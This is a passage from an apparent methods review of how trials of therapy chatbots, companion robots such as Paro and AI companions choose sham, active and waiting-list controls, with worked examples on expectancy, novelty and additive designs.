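Researchers must first name the ingredient they think produces the benefit, and "AI" is too vague. They might claim that a therapy chatbot helps by teaching techniques from cognitive behaviour therapy. The control could then be a chatbot that converses without teaching any. If the claim is that replies written for the individual help more than fixed ones, the control should teach the same techniques through fixed replies.

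Next comes a list of everything else the product supplies. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, mention time, attention, the bond with the user, expectancy, notifications and the look of the interface. For a chatbot that teaches therapy techniques, the matching might go like this:

| What the chatbot also supplies | What the control could supply |
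|---|---|
| Time | Sessions of the same number and length |
| Reminders | Messages on the same schedule |
| Interface | The same log-in, colours and layout |
| Conversation | A chat about neutral topics |
| Mood tracking | The same questionnaires at the same times |
| Contact with staff | The same welcome call and safety checks |
| Novelty and the label "AI" | The same description of both programs beforehand |

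Conversation is the hardest element to match in an active control. If Linda Michaels is right that talking about one's problems usually helps, a control chatbot that listens sympathetically is itself a treatment. Limiting the chat to hobbies and films reduces that risk, but people who came for help with depression may find it pointless, and then their expectations no longer match those of the treatment group.

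A sham also has to leave out the active ingredient. In the 68 sham-controlled trials that Bos and colleagues examined, researchers replaced the ingredient with something neutral in 48 and removed it in six. In seven others, they used a different active component that shouldn't affect the outcome. In the remaining seven, they used a weaker version of the product, such as a memory game that never gets harder.

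Researchers can test a sham before the main trial, as Gallegos, Potter and colleagues (2025) did in *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked for a sham version of KIOS, an app for people taking medication for opioid addiction. An earlier addiction app had won approval after a trial against usual treatment, which couldn't show whether its content had helped or just having an app. The sham copied KIOS's log-in, colours, buttons and emergency contacts, but replaced its tailored help with true-or-false questions about drugs three times a week.

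For four weeks, 21 patients used the sham. Their depression and quality of life did not change significantly, and 19 of the 20 who gave interviews believed they had been using an active treatment. Gallegos and colleagues judged the sham suitable, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds:

- A before-and-after test with 21 people can reliably detect only a change of about 0.6 standard deviations. The sham could have had a sizeable effect without showing it.
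- The patients had little reason to suspect a sham, because the researchers had told them they were evaluating an app that offered information. In a randomized trial, a consent form would normally mention the possibility.
- Most of them did not think the app would change their drug use. People can believe that an app is a real treatment and still expect little from it, so researchers need to ask about both.

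The Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire is a standard measure of how convincing a program seems and how much improvement people expect from it. Kaveladze and colleagues used it in every arm of the two trials of online content described in the previous section. The best time to give it is probably shortly after the first session. People can't judge a program they haven't seen, and if researchers wait until the end, those who happen to have improved may rate it more highly.

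Finally, researchers can ask people which arm they think they are in. If 80% of chatbot users and 75% of controls believe they have the real treatment, the two arms have similar beliefs. If only 30% of controls believe it, the placebo effects probably differ too. It is better to ask early here too, because someone who has recovered may infer that they had the real treatment. Kaveladze and colleagues tried to keep participants from knowing which kind of program they had, but did not check whether this worked.

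### Controls that offer too little

In a 2017 trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile randomly assigned 70 young adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to two weeks of Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, or to an e-book about depression in college students. Depression fell significantly more with Woebot, while anxiety fell in both groups. That version of Woebot followed a decision tree with prewritten replies and used language processing only at certain points, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025).

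The e-book controlled for little besides the information a chatbot might give. It had no daily check-ins and no character to talk to, and it was probably less exciting to receive. The result supports offering students Woebot instead of that e-book, but it can't show whether the therapy techniques caused the benefit, because *e* and π were almost certainly larger in the Woebot arm. The same doubt applies to the other book trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled.

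A trial with two controls suggests that reading material may add little. In *The Immediate Impact of App-Based Psychotherapeutic Exercises on Anxiety*, Sandkühler, Kahl and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,092 anxious American adults online and randomly assigned them to one of 12 exercises from the app Mind Ease or to one of two controls. People in the reading control got a text about anxiety, and people in the measurement-only control spent seven minutes doing whatever they would normally do. Everyone rated their anxiety before and after.

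Taken together, the exercises reduced anxiety by 0.8 standard deviations more than either the reading control or the measurement-only control. Reading the text therefore did about as much for anxiety as seven minutes of ordinary activity. The text was a fair match for time and appearance, since it took nearly as long as the exercises (8.9 minutes on average, against 9.8) and appeared on the same platform in the same style. But Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that participants probably expected less benefit from both controls than from the exercises. If so, the 0.8 difference still includes much of the placebo effect. It also reflects only relief within minutes, not lasting improvement.

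Comparing the exercises with each other partly avoids this problem. Their effects against the measurement-only control ranged from 0.5, for an exercise that asked people to spot common thinking errors, to 1.5 for mindful breathing. All 12 were plausible exercises in the same app, so each can serve as an active control for the rest. Differences this wide suggest that content matters. However, anxious people may well expect more from a breathing exercise than from a list of thinking errors, so Sandkühler and colleagues seem too confident in saying that unequal expectations do not affect these comparisons.

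### Controls that work themselves

Bos and colleagues reviewed trials that compared MindLight, a video game designed to reduce anxiety in children, with two different shams. In one, 134 children played either MindLight or a successful commercial game whose hero has to conquer frightening obstacles. Anxiety fell by comparable amounts in both groups, and the children found the commercial game more engaging. In the other, 109 children played either MindLight or the puzzle game Triple Town. Parents reported less anxiety with MindLight than with Triple Town, but the children did not. The choice of sham may not fully explain the different results, because the trials also differed in length and perhaps in who took part. But the commercial game may well have taught children something about overcoming fear. *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* notes that estimates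 of how much of a psychological treatment's effect is specific to it vary with how researchers construct the placebo.

Amo and Lieder (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience*, built a more careful sham but still faced this difficulty. InsightApp coaches people to question anxious thoughts and accept anxious feelings. For a week, 114 people used it, while another 114 used a version with questions about their personality and preferences, a memory task and an attention test. Total time was nearly equal, at about 161 and 154 minutes.

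Afterward, the two arms did not differ significantly on questionnaires about mental health and well-being, but they did in the daily reports. When someone had a more stressful day than usual, their anxiety rose 15% less with InsightApp than with the sham (7.64 points per unit of stress versus 9). Amo and Lieder call the results mixed. The analysis covered only the 197 people who followed the protocol, so it wasn't an intention-to-treat analysis, and the trial had only a 32% chance of detecting a small difference on the questionnaires.

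The sham may also have helped participants, since its attention and memory tasks train abilities that other studies have linked to well-being. Before the two arms diverged, everyone had also worked through two of InsightApp's own modules, on how they react to a difficult situation and which values they want to act on, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from those modules. In the notation above, λ was probably above zero.

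If a product and its sham produce similar results, an untreated arm helps to show whether both helped or neither did. One trial in Bos and colleagues' review, with 82 anxious people, tested a program meant to train attention away from threats. The program showed a threatening word and a neutral word together, then replaced one with the letter E. In the real version, the E always replaced the neutral word. The sham differed only in that the E replaced either word at random. Anxiety fell by similar amounts in both arms, and both did better than a waiting list.

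The trial therefore detected no added benefit from the rule about where the E appeared, and a comparison with the waiting list alone would have hidden this. Something else in the sessions may have helped, perhaps practice at concentrating on the task, or being on the waiting list may have held people back. A larger trial of similar training, with 429 people, also found no difference between the training and the sham, and its researchers accepted that the rule wasn't the active component.

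The trial in the previous section compared a generative AI tool from Limbic, a British company, with digital workbooks of exercises from cognitive behaviour therapy. If the exercises are what helps, the workbooks had most of the active ingredient, and the tie on anxiety and depression suggests that conversation adds little. The tie doesn't show that Limbic's tool is ineffective, but with only those two arms, the trial cannot show that either one works.

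### Whether an active control is enough

Even a control that matches time and attention may leave the two groups with different expectations. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013), in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, argue that researchers can credit a treatment with an improvement only if both groups expected to improve equally. Participants in a drug trial can't tell which pill they have because the pills look alike, but people who spend ten hours on a brain-training program know what they practised. Someone who has trained their memory will expect to do better on memory tests, and someone who has done crosswords instead probably won't. If expecting to do better makes people do better, the memory group can score higher even when the training is useless.

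The researchers tested part of this argument on video games. Earlier trials had found that action games improve attention and perception more than slower games do. According to the University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*, they ran two surveys of 200 people each. Participants watched a short video of an action game (Unreal Tournament) or a slower one (Tetris or The Sims), then saw the tests used in the trials and said whether playing the game would improve their scores. Participants expected the action game to help more on exactly the tests where its players had improved more.

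This match may mean that expectation produced the improvements, or that people are good at judging which skills a game exercises. A fast shooting game does look like practice for a test of fast attention. The surveys can't separate these explanations because nobody in them trained on the games and then took the tests. They do show that the usual control games left expectations unequal.

In the loneliness trial by Kaveladze and colleagues, the control was as long as the single session and had a similar structure. Participants still rated the single session 0.34 standard deviations higher on credibility and expected benefit, as Boot and Simons would predict. Yet loneliness fell about equally in both arms. If expectancy had a strong effect on loneliness, the single session should have reduced it more. The trial could have missed a small difference, though, and a wider gap in expectations, like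 the one between a chatbot and a leaflet, might matter more.

Unequal expectations make a result doubtful, but not necessarily false. Measuring expectations takes little effort, but few researchers do it. The review *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* covers 19 brain-training studies with healthy older adults from 2016 to 2018, after Boot and Simons had published their argument. Four measured expectations, and nine used an active control. Nine of the ten studies without an active control reported a benefit. Researchers also still disagree about whether action games improve cognition. Goncalves et al. (2026) cite nine studies that found cognitive gains and five that found no gains or even losses, and they note that critics still fault the field for not controlling expectations.

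### What the label "AI" does

Believing that a program uses AI may itself change what people expect from it, and experimenters can isolate this effect by describing an ordinary program as AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people solve word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adapting the task to help them. Nobody had AI support, and the difficulty was the same for everyone. Those who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though this could be because people who are good at word puzzles expect to do well.

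Boot and Simons suggest equalising expectations by misleading the control group about how much its activity will help, but the label "AI" may make expectations hard to change. In *"AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same"* (2024), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told people in writing that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance on a task of telling letters apart, although again there was no AI. Participants expected to do well even when warned that the AI would worsen their performance, and on average they did somewhat better when they believed an AI was present.

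Both experiments used short tasks, and neither measured symptoms or learning over weeks. They show that the word can change what people expect, which is a reason to use it in both arms or in neither. Using it for a control without AI deceives participants, so researchers would have to justify the deception to an ethics committee and tell participants afterward.

### How people fare on a sham

People improve while using shams. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) examined only the sham arms of 30 trials with 5,680 participants. Depression scores fell by 0.44 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.29 to 0.59), with a fall of 0.69 among people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder and 0.30 among people who were not patients. Results varied widely between trials, so the average is a poor guide to any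 particular one.

Researchers often call improvement on a sham the digital placebo effect, but the 0.44 also includes recovery over time and regression to the mean. Hosono and colleagues had no untreated arms, so they could not subtract these. In Krogsbøll and colleagues' older trials, placebo patients also improved by 0.44, and untreated patients improved by 0.24. If the same proportion held for digital shams, more than half of the improvement would have happened without them. That is only a guess, since the conditions and treatments were different.

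Even so, the sham figure is large compared with the effects chatbots show over their comparison conditions. Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, cite a meta-analysis of 39 chatbot trials that found effects of 0.28 to 0.31 on depression and anxiety. A company that reported only before-and-after change could show a larger effect for a sham than controlled trials typically find for a chatbot.

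Most trials of digital treatments avoid shams altogether. Bos and colleagues found 313 comparative studies of software for psychiatric and neurological conditions, and only 68 used one. In none of the 68 had researchers validated the sham first, although a few cited earlier work in which it had shown no benefit. Thirty-two trials reported how both arms changed:

| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Both improved, the product more | 13 |
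| Both improved by comparable amounts | 10 |
| Only the product improved | 7 |
| Neither improved | 2 |

The product outperformed the sham in 20 of the 32, which is some evidence that digital treatments can do more than occupy people. But only 11 of the 43 sham-controlled trials with results reported how engaged or satisfied people were in each arm, so some of those differences may have arisen because the sham was dull. When the product did no better than the sham, most researchers said the sham was too good or the trial too small, and only a few concluded that their product didn't work. In one such trial, of an alcohol app, people spent 31 minutes on the sham and 20 on the app.

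The names of control conditions add to the confusion. A smaller review by Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022), *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, found the terms sham, placebo control, digital control and attention-matched control in use, possibly with different meanings, so readers can learn little about a control from its label alone.

Nobody has yet done a count like the one by Bos and colleagues for chatbots built on large language models. Druart and colleagues plan to, but they have published only a protocol, and they had not begun screening studies when they wrote it. Their statement that controls in these trials are often undermatched is therefore a premise that the review will test. They intend to record whether each trial explains its choice of control, whether the control accounts for placebo responses, and who knew which arm people were in. They will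 also test whether the type or quality of the control is associated with positive results.

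## Companion robots and chatbots compared with toys, animals, videos and people

Researchers can easily make a sham version of a robot animal by switching the robot off, whereas a sham therapy app is hard to build. Paro is a Japanese robot shaped like a baby harp seal and about as heavy as a newborn baby. Its sensors and software let it move its tail and flippers, open and close its eyes, and make seal-like sounds in response to whoever is holding it. With its robotics disabled, Paro is a soft toy that looks and weighs the same. Comparing it with the working robot shows what the robotics add.

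### Paro against a switched-off Paro

In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran this comparison with 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned whole homes because residents of the same home might otherwise have come across each other's seals. Nine homes (138 residents) got Paro, ten (140 residents) got the disabled seal, and nine (137 residents) continued with usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed over the seal with a scripted introduction, left the resident to use it as they liked, and collected it after 15 minutes.

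Assistants filmed the residents, and coders measured how long each person showed pleasure, agitation and other states. Care staff also rated agitation over the previous two weeks on the short Cohen-Mansfield inventory, a 14-item questionnaire. The table gives the differences between arms in the main analysis, with effect sizes for those that were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Paro minus disabled seal | Paro minus usual care | Disabled seal minus usual care |
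|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (d = 0.61) | No seal to look at | No seal to look at |
| Positive talk | 3.61 (d = 0.29) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pleasure | 0.79 | 1.12 (d = 0.20) | 0.32 |
| Neutral expression (less is better) | 0.50 | −3.09 (d = −0.18) | −3.58 (d = −0.20) |
| Reduction in agitation, on video | 1.28 | 3.33 (d = 0.12) | 2.05 |
| Agitation rated by staff (less is better) | −0.99 | −1.89 | −0.90 |

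Paro improved mood and calmed people a little compared with usual care, but it only got people to look and talk more when compared with a Paro with its robotic features disabled. People naturally look at things that move, so this benefit is unsurprising, but Moyle and colleagues consider it valuable because most residents were otherwise sitting idle, wandering or asleep.

The robotics may still be useful even though the difference in mood was not significant. Compared with usual care, Paro reduced agitation on video by 3.33 points and the disabled seal reduced it by 2.05, or about 62% as much. Paro increased pleasure by 1.12 points and the disabled seal by 0.32, or about 29% as much. These percentages are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the robotics' effect on pleasure runs from −0.15 to 1.74, so the robotics could account for none or all of Paro's advantage over usual care on that measure.

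The disabled seal's one significant advantage over usual care, on neutral expression, is also doubtful. The first recordings, made before anyone had received a seal, already showed a gap of 3.64 points between those two arms, about the same as the later difference. The main analysis included 25 comparisons, of which one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance even if neither seal had any effect. The result for looking at the seal is too strong to be due to chance (P < 0.0001). The results for pleasure, positive talk and agitation, with P values of about 0.01, are less secure.

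The staff ratings found no differences, but they were imprecise. Many staff filled in the questionnaire partly or not at all, and the assignment of whole homes also cost precision. Residents of one home resemble each other, which reduces the information in a sample by a factor of:

1 + (residents per home − 1) × intracluster correlation

The intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between homes, was 0.068 for the staff ratings. With about 15 residents per home, this cuts the effective sample size by a factor of 1.95, so the 415 residents gave about as much information as 210 people assigned individually. The interval for Paro against usual care ran from 5.8 points better to 2.0 points worse. Residents' starting scores had a standard deviation of about 10.

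**Novelty.** In the first week, Paro gave residents much more pleasure than the same seal with its robotics disabled (5.51 points, d = 0.59). The advantage shrank to 1.62 points by the fifth week and 1.20 by the tenth, and neither difference was significant. A one-week trial with the same control would have shown a clear emotional benefit from the robotics. Anger also rose a little in the early weeks with Paro. Videos showed that residents were angry because the session had interrupted them, other residents kept handling the seal, or somebody took it away.

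### Which seal was better value

A cost analysis of the same trial, *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018), put the extra cost per resident at $50.47 for Paro and $37.26 for the disabled seal, relative to usual care. The disabled seal was slightly more cost-effective, at $12.85 for each point of reduction in staff-rated agitation, compared with $13.01 for Paro. In *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of claims about care robots, Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023) call Paro "far less cost-effective than a plush version", although the difference was only 16 cents per point.

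Which seal is better value depends on which reductions are used. Dividing the costs by these ratios gives reductions of 3.88 points for Paro and 2.90 for the disabled seal, which match the trial's raw average changes. The main analysis, which adjusted for the grouping of residents in homes, put the reductions at 1.89 and 0.90 points. With those figures, a point costs about $27 with Paro and $41 with the disabled seal, so Paro becomes the better buy. Neither set of reductions differed significantly between arms, so the analysis gives little reason to prefer either seal on value, though both were cheap. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy can be used effectively when money is short.

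### Usual care is not always idle

Reviews that pool trials of robot pets mostly compare the robots with usual care. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*, found that Paro reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.61) but had no measurable effect on depression (0.09 standard deviations worse, 95% interval −0.21 to 0.39).

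The two results come from different sorts of comparison. The agitation figure pools two trials, and for the larger, by Moyle and colleagues, Abbott and colleagues used the usual-care arm and left out the disabled seal. So the 0.32 includes whatever a soft object to hold does for people. The depression figure pools four trials, also labelled usual care, but in three of them the other residents had organised activities:

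- a reading group run by staff, as long and as frequent as the Paro sessions
- daily small groups for music, exercise and mental stimulation
- bus trips, crafts, films or bingo, sometimes with a live dog present

Paro may do little for depression, or it may do about as much as bingo and outings do.

Later reviews found effects of similar size on agitation, but with different degrees of certainty. Lu, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, found a reduction of 0.37 from three trials with 214 participants. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found a reduction of 0.32 from four trials, but their interval includes zero (−0.07 to 0.71). They used a statistical method that gives wider intervals when there are few trials, which is more appropriate here. Their estimated range for the true effect in a new setting runs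 from 0.89 in favour of the robot to 0.26 against it.

One of the four trials reported its results so unclearly that its table could be read as showing that symptoms got worse with Paro. Without that trial, the estimate falls to 0.23. Kim and Jeon rate the certainty of the evidence on agitation as very low.

### Dogs and soft toys

Researchers often justify robot animals as substitutes for live ones, which can bite, carry infections and need feeding. That makes a dog the natural comparison, but trials have had conflicting results on which animal residents prefer. According to Abbott and colleagues, residents in a New Zealand trial talked to Paro and stroked it more than they did a resident dog. In a Danish trial, 100 residents had short visits twice a week for six weeks from a person with a dog, a Paro or a soft toy cat. Aarhus University reports that the dog held their attention best. The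 results may differ because the New Zealand dog was familiar and Paro was new, whereas all three animals in Denmark came as visitors.

An American trial compared Sony's robot dog, AIBO, with a live dog and with routine care. Both dogs reduced loneliness by similar amounts compared with routine care. This suggests that AIBO can provide some of the benefit of a live dog, but the trial had only about 14 people per arm and could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. It also had no toy dog for comparison, so it couldn't test whether AIBO's movements and responses contributed to the benefit.

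Other researchers did compare robots with toys, on a small scale:

| Robot | Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cat (NeCoRo) | Plush cat | 9 | No difference in agitation or engagement |
| Robot dog (AIBO) | Toy dog | 13 | No difference in engagement |
| Paro | Stuffed lion | 30 | People talked more to Paro |

The first two results come from Haltaufderheide and colleagues' review, and the third from another review, *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*. A trial in which nine people each try both cats can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so "no difference" in the first row rules out very little. Overall, the small trials are consistent with the large one, in which the robotics increased talking and looking but had no clear effect on anything else.

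### The person who brings the robot

In most of these trials a member of staff led the session. Staff introduce the robot, pass it around, ask what its name should be and keep the conversation going, and a lonely resident may benefit from that as much as from the robot. Let *R* be the effect of the robotics, *O* the effect of having a soft object to hold and *H* the effect of the helper's company. If the effects simply add up, the designs measure different things:

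- robot with a helper, compared with usual care: *R* + *O* + *H*
- robot with a helper, compared with a toy and the same kind of helper: *R*
- robot left with the resident, compared with usual care: *R* + *O*
- robot with a helper, compared with a helper alone: *R* + *O*

Moyle and colleagues left residents alone with the seal for this reason. The small effects they found on mood may therefore be closer to what Paro does by itself than the larger effects of staff-led group sessions. But the groups may also have worked better because Paro needs a helper. A blinking seal gives a visitor and a resident something to talk about, and if part of the benefit comes only from having both the seal and the visitor, their separate effects do not add up to the total. Haltaufderheide and colleagues found that social benefits appeared mostly in group sessions. This weakens the argument that robots save staff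 time, since staff have to be there for them to work.

How much the human visitor matters may also depend on a person's level of impairment. When visitors brought a dog, a robot seal or a toy cat, the Danish researchers found that residents with severe impairment preferred to interact with the animal, real or artificial, while those who functioned better preferred the visitor.

Few researchers have measured *H* directly. *A Pilot RCT to Examine the Impact of a Therapy Dog Intervention* (Gee, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) has the right design for live dogs. It assigned 42 older hospital patients to visits from a dog and its handler, conversation with the handler alone, or usual care. The visits and conversations lasted 20 minutes a day for three days. Comparing the first two arms gives the effect of the dog, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the conversation. The same design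 would work for a robot.

*PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) compared Paro with human company. Forty-five hospital patients with dementia or delirium had two one-hour sessions with Paro, and 42 others spent the time with a research assistant. Agitation started at about 9.3 points in both arms. After 20 minutes it was 3.9 with Paro and 7.0 with the assistant, a significant difference that faded within the hour. Pain scores were also lower with Paro on the first day (0.9 against 1.8 after an hour). On the second day there was no difference in pain, and Cacchione and colleagues say the findings did not persist. Company alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop in agitation with Paro at 20 minutes, but novelty could, as it could explain the first-week results in Moyle and colleagues' trial.

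Another way to hold the helper constant is to give everyone the robot and vary how often they use it. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, six group homes with 85 participants used Paro, a robotic seal, once or three times a week for a month, without health professionals. Caregivers reported 3.29 points less burden with three sessions (P = 0.03). Residents' symptoms were 1.98 points less severe, but this difference was not significant (P = 0.068). Both groups had the robot, so the trial measures only the effect of two more sessions a week. The caregivers who gave the ratings also almost certainly knew how often the robot was used.

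Human operators take part in some robots' conversations. BOCCO emo is a small talking robot that researchers gave to lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* describes it as operator-mediated, so human operators had a part in the communication it provided around the clock. The researchers assigned 36 people to get the robot immediately and 37 to get it later. With this waiting-list design, a benefit could come from the robot or from the operators. To separate the two, the comparison group would need to talk to the same operators by telephone.

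The recruitment flyers described in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* invited people to chat with a robot every day and did not emphasise loneliness, which should have kept expectations of benefit down. But the researchers admitted only people above a loneliness threshold, so regression to the mean will have lowered loneliness scores in both arms. The later analysis of who benefited most pools the before-and-after changes of both arms, so it can't remove that effect.

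*Digital bridges to social connection*, a meta-analysis of digital help for loneliness, found a large effect for robot pets compared with no treatment (1.17 standard deviations) and almost none for conversational robots (0.08). There were only two trials of each kind and the intervals overlap, so this is not good evidence that robot pets work better than conversational robots.

### Companion chatbots against videos and people

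Researchers have to compare a companion chatbot with other activities because it has no body that they could switch off for a control condition. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than activities such as watching YouTube videos. In another, using a companion reduced people's loneliness consistently over a week. The researchers also found that feeling heard explained much of the benefit.

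Each comparison rules out a different explanation. Videos occupy people and may amuse them, so distraction alone doesn't explain the companion's advantage over videos. But videos don't answer, so the advantage may come from any kind of conversation. The comparison with a person is the most impressive, but the researchers supplied that person. A chat with a stranger may be a poor substitute for a call to a friend or a sister, and matching it is an easier test. The companion and the person may also have tied because the trial was too small to detect a difference.

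Expectancy is less of a worry here than in most chatbot trials, because people underestimated how much the companion would help them. The experiments cannot show whether the relief people report right after a conversation, or during one week, makes them less lonely in the long run. Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot may be less inclined to go out and see people, and a comparison over minutes can't detect that.

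### The dispute over the reference condition

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, some by text and others by voice. The researchers also randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal topics or whatever they wanted. People were less lonely on average at the end, but those who used the chatbot more each day tended to have worse outcomes, such as less contact with other people.

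The researchers used the open-ended condition as the reference and reported the other two conditions' results as differences from it. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* that this blurs the comparison, because people in the open-ended condition could also talk about personal matters. They think the non-personal condition is the better placebo because it has everything except the personal conversation.

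Suppose a share *s* of the open-ended conversation was personal, and that effects are proportional to the amount of personal talk. Then the difference between the personal and open-ended conditions is:

(1 − *s*) × (personal − non-personal)

If 40% of the open-ended talk was personal, the contamination formula implies that the analysis would show only 60% of the effect of personal conversation. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the choice of reference condition doesn't change the data. Subtracting the non-personal result from the personal one gives the contrast that Ophir and colleagues want, and only the margin of error needs recalculating.

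The non-personal condition is the better reference for measuring the effect of personal conversation. But a company deciding whether to steer its users towards personal conversation would want to compare that with the open-ended condition, in which nobody steers them.

The non-personal condition did not behave like a harmless placebo either. As use increased, contact with other people fell less steeply in the non-personal condition than in the open-ended one, as one would expect if personal talk replaced human company. But loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use trended worse with non-personal conversation, though only one of those three trends was statistically significant. The effects were tiny. Ophir and colleagues put the largest at β = 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05.

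Neither reference can show how the chatbot affected people's loneliness, because everyone in the trial had a chatbot. The average fall in loneliness is only a before-and-after change, so it is weaker evidence than Ophir and colleagues suggest when they treat it as the study's main finding and say it fits the clinical view that being heard helps people. The random assignment does support the narrower claim that the chatbot's form mattered, since loneliness fell most with an engaging voice.

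### Heavy use and loneliness

Ophir and colleagues' other main criticism is that nobody assigned people to use the chatbot more or less, so lonely people may simply have used it more. People spent only 5.32 minutes a day on it on average, and the heaviest user spent less than 28. Ophir and colleagues therefore find it more plausible that distress led to use than that a few minutes a day caused distress.

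They illustrate this with an imaginary participant, Jonny, who starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot a lot and improves to 22. He is still lonelier than most people, so a model of final scores might seem to blame the chatbot for his loneliness. They recommend modelling the change in scores instead. But the researchers had already adjusted for starting scores, and then the two models give the same answer:

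- final = *a* + *b* × start + *c* × use
- final − start = *a* + (*b* − 1) × start + *c* × use

The second line is the first with the starting score subtracted from both sides, so the effect of use, *c*, is the same in both. The model compares Jonny with people who also started very lonely, so his improvement counts as evidence that the chatbot helps.

Adjusting for starting scores does not rule out other causes of both heavier chatbot use and feeling worse. Two people can start equally lonely, and one of them may lose a job or a partner in the second week, feel worse and turn to the chatbot more. Ophir and colleagues recommend experiments that vary how long people use a chatbot, clearer placebo conditions and a comparison with conventional psychological treatment. They also warn that failing to show harm in four weeks of light use does not show that companions are safe.

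Research on robots has a similar gap. Kim and Jeon searched for randomized trials up to April 2026, and the newest of the 34 they included dates from 2024. They single out two that gave the comparison arm matched attention. One is Moyle and colleagues' trial with the switched-off robot seal. The other compared a robot with a therapist for 15 autistic children, and eye contact improved about equally in both arms.

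## The same product without its AI, and a general chatbot

Researchers can compare a robot seal with the same seal switched off to measure what its robotics add to a soft toy. They can test a tutor or therapy program in much the same way, by giving both arms the same lessons, exercises and layout but turning on the AI for only one. Trialists call this an additive design.

A developer can use an additive trial to find out whether the AI is worth including. Someone choosing a product may care more about whether it works better than ChatGPT or another general chatbot, which they can use for free. Testing that requires a different comparison arm.

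### What the additive design isolates

Let *c* stand for the effect of everything in the product except the AI, and *a* for what the AI adds. As before, *f* is the improvement that would have happened anyway. If the effects add up, the average changes are:

- product with AI: *a* + *c* + *f*
- product without AI: *c* + *f*
- no product: *f*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *a*. The rest of the product cancels out along with *f*, so a trial with only these two arms doesn't show whether the course is good or useless. An AI that adds 0.1 standard deviations might be part of a course that improves outcomes by 0.5, or of one that does nothing. Researchers need a third arm without the product, which gives them *c* and *a* + *c* as well.

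*a* is what the AI adds to one particular product. An AI tutor may add a lot to a bare list of exercises but little to a program that already shows a worked solution after each mistake. If people know which version they have, *a* also includes the effect of their expectations about AI. When time is fixed, as in a school lesson, time with the AI replaces other practice, so *a* is the benefit of the AI minus the benefit of the practice it displaced.

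Research on older educational software shows why it is worth measuring the effect of the technology separately from the rest of a program. In *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech*, Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2024) point out that software programs in schools often bring extra learning time and extra help from staff. Their experiment with more than 4,000 schoolchildren in rural China separated the effect of the software from these extras. The program as a whole improved academic results, but the technology generally added little or nothing over pencil and paper. If the researchers had only compared children who had the program with children who did not, they would have attributed the whole gain to the software.

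### A therapy course with neutral replies

*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes an additive trial with a waiting list as its third arm. The researchers recruited 1,187 adults in Japan with at least mild symptoms of depression from a research company's panel. They randomly assigned 396 to an online therapy course with AI feedback, 397 to the same course without it, and 394 to the waiting list.

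The course had six weekly sessions. In each, people watched a 15-minute video and did a written exercise, in which they described an upsetting situation and the thoughts and feelings that came with it, then questioned those thoughts. In the AI version, an animated character responded to what they wrote with sympathetic messages, and smiled or looked sad to match. It also gave advice, for example when somebody entered a feeling where a thought belonged. In the other version, people got neutral replies such as "Uh-huh", whatever they wrote.

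Both groups heard only that they would be using "the latest technology", which should have kept their expectations similar. Both also rated the course at about 21 points out of 32. This is a much closer match than an e-book or a waiting list offers.

| | Course with AI | Course without AI | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score at the start (0 to 27) | 8.79 | 8.73 | 8.81 |
| After seven weeks | 7.90 | 7.75 | 8.28 |
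| Three months later | 7.37 | 7.17 | 7.86 |
| Total fall | 1.42 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| Attended at least three of six sessions | 47.5% | 39.8% | No sessions |

Depression fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Three months after the course, the advantage over the waiting list was slightly smaller for the AI version (d = 0.10) than for the version without AI, which gave neutral replies (d = 0.13).

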